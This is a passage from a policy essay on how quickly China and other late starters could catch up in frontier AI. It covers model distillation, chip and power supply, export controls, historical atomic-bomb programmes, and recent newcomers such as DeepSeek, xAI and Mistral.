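American developers teach a model to solve hard problems by letting it experiment and rewarding it for success, which takes a great deal of compute. A follower can skip much of this through distillation. A small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's own best model, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

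Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on Chinese companies doing this to American models. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 accounts, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, describe the accounts as fraudulent. A second report, in September, covered five Chinese companies and more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone accounted for 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

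On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency officially accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models and called the activity aggressive, malicious and targeted, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Chinese officials had already answered similar complaints in July, at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* attributes this account to an American official.

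They have a point about the technique. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI itself offers customers tools for distillation. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American companies also build products on Chinese open-weight models. But downloading a model its developer has published is different from using thousands of fake accounts to copy one whose terms of service forbid it.

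The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that distillation shortens China's lag behind the United States by six and a half months, according to ChinaTalk. IFP calculates from the American advantage in compute that China should be about 13 months behind, and it bases its estimate of distillation's effect partly on experiments like DeepSeek's. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

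I would treat these estimates as rough. Experiments on small models show that distillation works, but not how much it adds to a model already near the frontier. Followers also learn in other ways. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. ChinaTalk adds that followers can buy training data cheaply a few months after the leaders paid full price. It therefore suspects that China gains somewhat more than six and a half months from American work as a whole.

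The pattern of strengths and weaknesses fits the accusations. The largest distillation campaigns concentrated on coding, where ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States. But coding tools sell well, so Chinese companies would have a reason to concentrate on them anyway.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users, which should provide a better test of how much distillation helps China. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers collect. If distillation saves China half a year, its lag should grow noticeably as the new defences take effect. But resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and the actions a model takes while coding remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. The US government has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so if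 the lag grows, it will be difficult to tell which measure caused it.

### When the leader withholds its models

All these measurements use model release dates. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while evidence suggests that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to its estimate of China's lag, for a total of nine months.

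Withholding models for longer would make the measured lag even less reliable. Suppose the leader holds every model back for another six months. A follower that does all its own research would still be nine months behind the leader's internal models, but only one month behind the released ones, so it would seem to have almost caught up.

A follower that learns only from released models has to wait six months longer for each one. It stays seven months behind the public frontier but falls fifteen months behind the internal one. The measured lag would therefore shrink or stay the same, while the true lag would stay the same or grow.

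China is somewhere between these two followers. ChinaTalk concludes that longer release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that today's lag does not predict how fast China would catch up if the United States deliberately slowed down. China's capability comes partly from its own chips, data and researchers and partly from the United States, and only the domestic part would keep growing at its old speed.

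Outsiders have some protection as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their models, since nobody can take back a downloaded model. But an outsider that builds only on those models will usually be at least as far behind the leader as China is.

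## Chips, power and money: how long the inputs take to build

To stop depending on other people's models, a state has to train its own, which takes chips, electricity, buildings and people who know how to use them. By early January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Those chips need more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

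### Who has the chips

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 11% in gigawatts but only 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese hardware needs more electricity to do the same work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts to run chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the worldwide figures above imply about 0.7. With 5% of the world's H100-equivalents, each needing 2.5 times as much power as those elsewhere, China would account for nearly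 12% of the power. Measuring in gigawatts is useful for planning a grid but overstates how large a model China can train.

The 5% figure from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also counts only chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made at home. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes all of these and puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of a world total of 20 million. Over a million of those are rented, and the United States could cut them off more easily than chips already in China.

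### Europe's share until 2031

Europe 2031 estimates that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI compute today. It forecasts that this share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall to just under 5% in 2031. Europe's capacity would grow from 2.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to over 17 in 2031, but the rest of the world would build faster. By 2031 the United States would have around 70% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and all other countries together 10%.

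The forecast starts from an AI Futures Project projection of 300 gigawatts worldwide in 2030 and extends it to 373 gigawatts in 2031. As a check, it estimates the potential chip output of the world's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. About 700 machines, with half their capacity used for AI, could make enough chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. The forecast also assumes that companies finish most of the European data centres they have announced and that European policy becomes no more ambitious. The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic about other countries and expects the United States and China to hold practically all AI compute by the end of the decade.

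*Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND study (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), counts chips instead of gigawatts. It found about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating in Europe at the start of 2026 and 1.4 million in the United States. With confirmed and likely projects included, Europe would have about 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. RAND's American count for 2026 is far below Epoch AI's, so it must cover a narrower set of sites, and the ratios are more informative than the totals. The American advantage shrinks from 11 to 1 to about 6 to 1 in RAND's figures, while Europe 2031 implies about 14 to 1 in 2031. Part of the difference may be due to RAND's American figure for 2030 being a minimum.

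All these numbers measure where chips are, not who controls them. An American company can own a data centre in Norway and use it to train an American model.

### How long a frontier programme takes

An outsider that buys its chips abroad has to complete the following steps, most of which can overlap.

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Order and install chips | 6–12 months |
| Get electricity | Little wait at a site with a large spare connection; about 5 years for a typical new power project |
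| Build the data centre | 1–3.6 years from the start of construction |
| Hire a team | 1–2 years (an assumption) |
| Train and refine a model | 6–18 months |

The times for chips and training come from a chip policy specialist who took part in a 2025 debate about export controls. These times assume a willing seller. Europe 2031 notes that chipmakers are already producing as much as they can, so a newcomer mostly gets chips that would have gone to someone else. Sales also depend on US export policy. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes an agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Earlier that year, the Biden administration had tried to cap chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule.

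Electricity can take much longer. The European think tank interface describes waits of several years for a grid connection in Europe and little spare capacity for large new users. In the United States, a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years and a transmission line about ten, and the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. A programme that needs power quickly would therefore look for an old industrial site that still has its grid connection. Europe 2031 mentions such sites in Germany and Poland.

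Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to measure construction times from the start of land clearing, and normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. By this method, large American sites take between just over a year and 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The fastest is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now owned by SpaceX. Quartz (2026) reported that it was on course to reach a gigawatt in 12 months. A newcomer would probably take longer, because the companies in the sample have built many data centres before and the measured times exclude the search for a site.

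Despite its reputation for fast construction, China has not built especially quickly at Horinger. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building opened 20 months later, in June 2025. By August 2026 the site had reached only 170 megawatts.

There is little comparable evidence on how long hiring takes. One to two years seems reasonable for a state that can pay frontier salaries, and it can hire the team while the buildings are under construction.

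A programme needs at least a year to build the data centre and six months to train the model, so one that starts in January 2027 has its first large model in mid-2028. If construction takes two years and training takes one, it finishes in January 2030, just as a three-year timeline runs out. The slowest American construction time and a long training run delay the finish to early 2032, and a five-year wait for power delays it to mid-2033. An outsider therefore has to get almost everything right on a three-year timeline, but on a ten-year timeline even the slowest of these programmes finishes with more than three years to spare.

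But a large model may still be behind the frontier when it is finished. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. If that continues, the largest run three years from now will use about 74 times as much compute as today's largest, and a data centre designed to match today's leaders will be far too small to compete.

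Reproducing an old result takes less compute over time, however. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, a 23-fold fall in three years. An outsider with a fairly modest cluster could therefore match today's best models by 2030. Whether it could get closer to the leaders depends on how much it can spend and on whether they keep scaling up, which they may not manage for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that worldwide capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

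### What it costs

A typical frontier data centre costs about $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. About $30 billion of that pays for computing hardware. The total cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt if the gigawatt also has to power cooling and other overheads, because fewer servers fit. At these prices, Europe's growth from 2.3 to 17 gigawatts would cost roughly $440–650 billion.

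Andersson Lipcsey and Negele say Europe is behind mainly because it lacks capital. McGuire reported in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, although he thinks this is mainly because Chinese companies cannot get enough chips to fill more buildings.

Spending more can shorten some delays. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a year sooner. A year would be worth far more to a government that believes superintelligence is three years away.

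### Making chips at home

A state that cannot buy chips, or does not trust its supplier, has to make them, which takes much longer. Designing an AI chip takes roughly two years once engineers have settled its specifications. A chip factory takes two to three years to build in Taiwan and longer elsewhere. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and needed about five years to get it into production, even though it already knew how to make the chips.

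China also needs its own chipmaking machines. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the world's EUV lithography machines, and export controls keep them out of China. Epoch AI expects China to produce its own only after 2030. Until then SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use older machines and expose each layer several times, which is slower and wastes more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's newest chips.

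For now, the tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM and half with slower memory instead.

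Those 1.5 million chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips add up to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage would be far larger. Epoch AI multiplies two ratios to estimate it:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
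| Combined advantage | about 200× | about 100× |

China's memory problem should therefore ease considerably by 2028, but Nvidia's chips will have improved so much that Huawei will still make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Even smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China's domestic supply would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processors on top of each other to fit in more transistors without finer printing. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and so less likely to contain a defect. At a defect rate that leaves 70% of phone-sized chips working, only 12% of full-sized AI chips would work, and under 2% of stacked pairs, because both chips in a pair have to work. Huawei aims to ship its first stacked AI chip in 2030, while Nvidia expects to have stacked chips in 2028.

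Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, around a seventh of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. This would still be more than ten times Huawei's current output, and enough to train very large models.

These comparisons leave out other Chinese chip designers, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, and they measure arithmetic, where Huawei is weakest. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for some kinds of work, Huawei's output would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028. But Huawei's software is immature, so its chips probably achieve less in practice than on paper. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers and had to go back to Nvidia. Meituan, a delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000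 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* says this still needs checking.

China's chip industry will not be able to match Nvidia on a three-year timeline. It might on a ten-year timeline, but that depends on lithography machines that do not exist yet.

### How far China's electricity helps

China can add power more easily than most countries. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of the United Kingdom's. China and the United States could supply that much with less difficulty.

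But extra power is of little use to a country that is short of chips. At Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, one year's output would need 25–38 gigawatts, and China's ability to build power stations quickly would start to matter.

Cheap electricity is a limited advantage, and even free electricity would not make up for much worse chips. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of power costs about $530 million a year, while the data centre that uses it costs $30 billion or more.

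China's advantage in power could become important if American companies run out of electricity for their chips. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the view that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it may have EUV machines by then and will not face the same power shortages. This is a reason to take China more seriously if superintelligence is ten years away, though it is irrelevant if superintelligence arrives in three.

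### Training across several sites

Outsiders short of power can also split a training run between data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think spreading the sites out would help Europe. Utilities are more willing to promise power to several small sites than to one enormous one, and a developer can apply in several countries at once instead of waiting in a single queue. More governments also get a share of the benefits, so they have less reason to block each other.

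Pooling would let Europe train a single model across several clusters, most of which are too small for frontier training on their own, but it would not add any chips. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents. All the chips RAND counted in Europe at the start of 2026 would come to about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, and using them all for training would leave none for anything else. The 3.2 million that RAND expects by 2030 would be a more serious resource, if their owners agreed to pool them.

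### The dispute over export controls

The United States began restricting China's access to chipmaking machines in 2019 and to AI chips in 2022. Whether this was wise depends partly on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives soon, the controls hold China back when it matters most, and a Chinese chip industry that matured in 2035 would be too late to make a difference. If it arrives late, the controls may have given China a reason and enough time to build that industry.

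There is some evidence that the controls are encouraging Chinese chipmakers. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). More customers will also find more faults in Huawei's software, which Epoch AI thinks could help it improve faster than its specifications suggest. Egan supports stronger enforcement but warns that China's investment could eventually produce a supply chain beyond American control.

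It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China was already trying to make its own chips, and after Washington lifted its ban on one Nvidia chip, the H20, in July 2025, Beijing itself restricted imports. McGuire argues that the controls are working, since Huawei is falling further behind. He estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's better H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On a three-year timeline, selling the chips would therefore help China more than any investment in chip factories.

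David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2025 that chip policy matters little whether AI takes off quickly or progresses gradually. If takeoff comes before 2028, new factories and power stations will be finished too late to affect who has the chips. If progress is gradual, AI will spread everywhere long before a few extra percentage points of growth give anyone a decisive advantage. Chips will also tend to go wherever they earn the most despite government controls, which act like a tax that smugglers and cloud companies find ways to avoid. Manheim expects the countries that use AI best to gain the most.

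Specialists in chip policy raised several objections:

- Many plausible dates fall between these two cases. China seems unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before about 2035, so controls could matter for any date before then.
- Controls on different goods take effect at different speeds. A ban on chips affects AI models within one or two years. A ban on chipmaking machines takes until about 2030.
- Controls do not have to be watertight. A country with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many AI agents, even if its rival's models are equally good.
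- Renting chips abroad is a poor substitute for owning them, because the United States could cut off access.

Manheim accepted much of this, and concluded that policy on where to make chips may still not matter, but that export controls probably do. Manheim still objected that controls on chipmaking machines that only take effect in 2030 are no use to people who expect AGI in 2029, and worried that fighting over hardware would make it harder for countries to cooperate against loss of control. Manheim also expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production after 2035. One critic doubted this, citing a forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, against about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined.

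I think the objections are right about chips and Manheim is right about machines, at least on a three-year timeline.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects export controls to become more effective over time, contrary to the usual view. It argues that China can keep up with fewer chips than the United States if one company has enough of them in one place. For a while, China can get those chips from smugglers, legal purchases and its own factories, but these sources will fall short once a single model requires millions of chips.

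CSIS therefore expects China to centralise its compute and to hide its weaknesses and strengths, perhaps by building data centres at aluminium smelters, where nobody would notice the power use. It also expects China to look for ways around the obstacles, such as new kinds of lithography and algorithms that need less compute. Since some of these could produce a sudden breakthrough, CSIS warns that the United States might learn of a major advance only a year or two later. On a three-year timeline, that delay could take up most of the remaining time.

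So far, China has shown little sign of centralising chips on the scale CSIS expected. CSIS thought China could already match the largest American training clusters, which then had about 100,000 chips, and could probably keep up as they grew to several hundred thousand. The Chinese cluster at Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, while the largest American cluster now has more than a million. By ChinaTalk's count, China has enough chips to fill Colossus 2 twice, but more than a third are in other countries and competing companies hold the rest. Beijing could order those companies to pool their chips, which would be much faster than building a chip industry.

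## Late starters that tried to catch up

Adding up delivery and construction times gives an estimate of how long catching up should take, which can be compared with how long past attempts took. The best-documented attempts are the atomic bomb programmes of the 1940s. Since 2023, several companies and governments have also tried to catch up in AI.

### Germany's decision in 1942

Germany started early. Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the army's ordnance office took over the city's main physics institute as soon as the war began. By July 1940 its physicists knew of two possible explosives, a rare form of uranium and a new element, now called plutonium, that a reactor would produce.

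For two years, nobody asked the scientists in Germany's nuclear project when they could deliver a weapon. Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, explains that most Germans thought the war was nearly won, so the army had no need for a wonder weapon. By December 1941 the advance into the Soviet Union had stalled, and Army Ordnance asked the project's directors when nuclear weapons would be ready and whether they could decide the war. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, had just written a report that was vague about timing. His reactor needed five to ten tonnes of heavy water, and Germany could not produce that much in 1942 without many more workers. Army Ordnance concluded that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons and handed the project to a civilian research council. Walker's later book, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), gives the same reason, that Germany could not make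 bombs in time to affect the outcome.

Writing about AI often repeats a more precise version of the story. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, says that the physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three to four years. Heisenberg was less definite when he spoke to Speer in June 1942. According to Walker, he said that if the war with America lasted several more years, nuclear energy might one day suddenly decide it. Germany continued the research with generous funding from Speer but never attempted a crash programme.

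The expected date of a bomb mattered only relative to the end of the war. In July 1941 a British government committee known as MAUD estimated that a bomb would take about two to three years. This was not much less than the German estimate, but Britain and the United States went ahead because they expected the war to last at least that long. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, points out that the months from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 were decisive for both sides. The Germans cut their project's priority because a bomb seemed too difficult to make during the war, while the Americans expanded theirs because a bomb might decide a long war.

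On its own terms, the German decision was probably correct, since even the United States, with far greater resources, did not test its first bomb until ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Besides timing, Reed lists poor coordination, infighting and Allied attacks as obstacles, and thinks the chance of a German bomb was always remote. *Are you really in a race?* adds shortages of raw materials and labour, and Heisenberg's inability to guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

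Germany's withdrawal did not slow the American bomb project, because the scientists who had pressed for it still believed they were racing Hitler. The essay suggests that this mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union began its crash programme to build an atomic bomb after the United States had already built one. The historian David Holloway describes the delay in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). A spy sent the MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941, but the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, doubted that it could produce anything during the war, and as late as May 1945 he and Beria were asking for only about 400 more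 staff. Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

Germany had given up because a bomb would come too late for the current war. Stalin was thinking about the next war, which he expected in twenty or thirty years, so a bomb in 1949 would be early. He rejected the equivalent of the third premise in the argument about superintelligence, because he thought a bomb was worth an enormous effort even if it arrived years after the leader's.

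In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get the uranium for its atomic bomb project. The United States and its allies controlled 97% of the known supply, and Soviet prospectors did not find large deposits in occupied eastern Germany until 1946. Kurchatov estimated that 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, which a Soviet team found in a German town, saved about a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

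The Soviet Union also had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. Kurchatov and his chief designer decided to copy the bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Kurchatov originally aimed for 1947, but problems with plutonium production, including a year-long shutdown of the first production reactor, delayed the test until 29 August 1949.

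The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme to build a bomb, slightly longer than the three and a half years the Manhattan Project took to invent it. This seems to be typical. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although every later one knew it could be done.

Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, estimated that spying saved the project one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), though he had some reason to play down the spies' contribution. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can put a number on the time saved, since Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the information and repeated all the work themselves. Most of the effort in building a bomb goes into making the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets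 had to work out most of the methods for that on their own. Holloway adds that Soviet physics was already strong. In 1941 two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium, so the country had people who could use what the spies sent.

Many American scientists argued in the late 1940s that Hiroshima had given away the only real secret, that a bomb would work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought industrial know-how was also a secret, and that keeping it would delay rivals and raise their expenses. Both had a point, since Hiroshima convinced Stalin to commit the resources, but Soviet engineers could not learn from it how to run a plutonium plant.

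### How the leader misjudged its follower

American experts were poor at predicting when the Soviet Union would catch up. In September 1948, less than a year before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. Groves's estimates in 1945 ranged from five to twenty years. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, which was closer but still too long.

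Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give later dates for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Groves knew the United States had cornered the uranium supply and that Soviet industry was in ruins. These obstacles did slow the Soviet project, as he expected, but he underestimated how far Stalin could force a poor country to work on a single goal. He also believed uranium was scarce, when hardly anyone had looked for it.

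American confidence about China today rests partly on similar knowledge about chips, memory and lithography machines. The comparison is a reason for caution about forecasts that assume a rival will make a normal effort. But control over chipmaking equipment should last longer than control over uranium did, because prospectors can find a mineral within a year if it is there, while China has to develop an advanced lithography machine and then learn to produce it in quantity.

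### Britain, and the move to hydrogen bombs

Britain had been ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research in 1941, but it could not match American spending. In July 1942 the minister responsible, John Anderson, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was losing its value and that it should merge the two projects while it still had something to offer. The merger followed in 1943, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with allies.

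The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, almost six years later. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union, even though some of its leading scientists had helped to build the American bomb, because its effort was much smaller. The country was nearly bankrupt and ran the project as a civil-service programme on civil-service pay.

Less than a month after Britain's first atomic test, the United States moved further ahead by testing its first hydrogen bomb, which had a yield of ten megatons. Britain tested hydrogen bombs of its own in 1957. Catching up helped it regain access to American nuclear weapons information, and the United States resumed full cooperation the following year.

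The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States tested one of comparable design. Holloway believes that Soviet physicists found the crucial idea themselves, although American tests had shown them that very large explosions were possible. But the Soviet Union fell further behind in total firepower. For most of the 1950s it had perhaps a tenth as many weapons as the United States. A later Russian study concluded that the United States could not have won a war with the thousand or so bombs it had in 1953, but that by 1957 it could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

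The American lead was therefore most dangerous eight years after the Soviet Union had supposedly caught up. Yet the United States did not use its lead to dominate its rival, either then or during its four years as the only nuclear power. That is some evidence against the third premise, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a few bombs can deter a much stronger enemy and nobody knows whether a weaker AI could do the same.

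### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 seemed to show that catching up in AI had become cheap. Its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which was first shown in September 2024 and worked through problems step by step before answering. R1 was based on DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. In *DeepSeek v3*, Willison judged V3 comparable to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then about six months old. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5,576,000.

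DeepSeek estimated its training cost at $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, rather than reporting what it spent. It trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, so the run took about eight weeks. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found these numbers plausible and, if anything, high for a model of this design. Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

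But the $6 million figure for V3 excludes most of the cost of developing it. S&P Global points out that it covers only the final training run, not salaries, research or experiments. It also excludes the cost of owning the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips of several types, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* puts the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, almost 300 times the training figure, and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. Some of this spending supported High-Flyer's trading rather than AI models, but a newcomer with only $6 million could not have trained V3.

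DeepSeek had a head start in other ways too. High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, before American export controls, and had years of experience running it. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and had released several models by the time it trained V3, and it had developed some of the techniques that made V3 so efficient. It could also study the designs that Meta and others had published.

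OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret but showed that training a model to reason at length produced large gains. Followers could then see which direction was worth pursuing, as the Soviet Union could after Hiroshima. DeepSeek reached a similar result in about four months, compared with four years for the Soviet Union, partly because it already had the inputs and infrastructure it needed, while the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build reactors.

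### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It raised about $12 billion in 2024. That summer it installed 100,000 H100s in an old appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, and soon doubled the number. Using an existing building saved most of the construction time, and mobile gas turbines supplied electricity while the company waited for grid power.

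xAI's Grok 3 model took first place on the voting site LM Arena in February 2025, less than two years after the company started. Grok 4 led Artificial Analysis's index from July 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later. xAI has since become part of SpaceX.

No other newcomer has gone from nothing to the top of a broad capability ranking as quickly as xAI, which makes it the best evidence that a late starter can reach the frontier within three years. But xAI could buy as many of the best chips as Nvidia would sell it, needed no export licence, and recruited from the world's largest pool of experienced researchers without asking most of them to move abroad. A foreign government with the same money would not automatically have had any of these advantages.

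### Mistral, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Mistral AI started in Paris a month after xAI. Its three founders brought experience from Google DeepMind and Meta. Within eight months it had released a model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most tests, although GPT-4 was already much better.

Money and chips were the larger difference. By September 2025, Mistral had raised somewhat under €3 billion, more than half of it in a single round led by ASML. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. xAI had been using clusters more than thirty times that size since 2024. An uncertain estimate puts Mistral within about eight months of the frontier in the spring of 2025, but Large 3 was released without the kind of reasoning training that OpenAI had introduced a year earlier.

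South Korea has made a more deliberate attempt. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and Upstage, to build "sovereign" models with at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones. The planned budget was about 530 billion won ($390 million), a thirtieth of what xAI raised in 2024. Much of the support is access to chips, roughly 500 to 1,000 advanced Nvidia processors per team. The government planned to eliminate teams at regular intervals until two were left.

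In the first evaluation, in January 2026, the government dropped Naver, one of the country's strongest AI companies, because its model included a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. That decision discouraged reusing other developers' weights, which is one of the things that make catching up fast. LG's K-EXAONE did best. LG reported that it slightly outscored Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on average, but those were both open-weight models from 2025 and well short of the frontier. South Korea's open-weight models were still far behind China's in July 2026.

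A state that wants independence may forbid the borrowing that would help it most. The Soviet Union faced the same choice and copied the American bomb before developing its own designs. South Korea might also make more progress with more hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply it with more than 260,000 chips over several years, though most are for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai, not the sovereign model teams.

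The United Arab Emirates had money and access to chips early on. In September 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B, which it had trained on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. By the institute's own account the model fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The amount of arithmetic in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data:

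- Falcon-180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations
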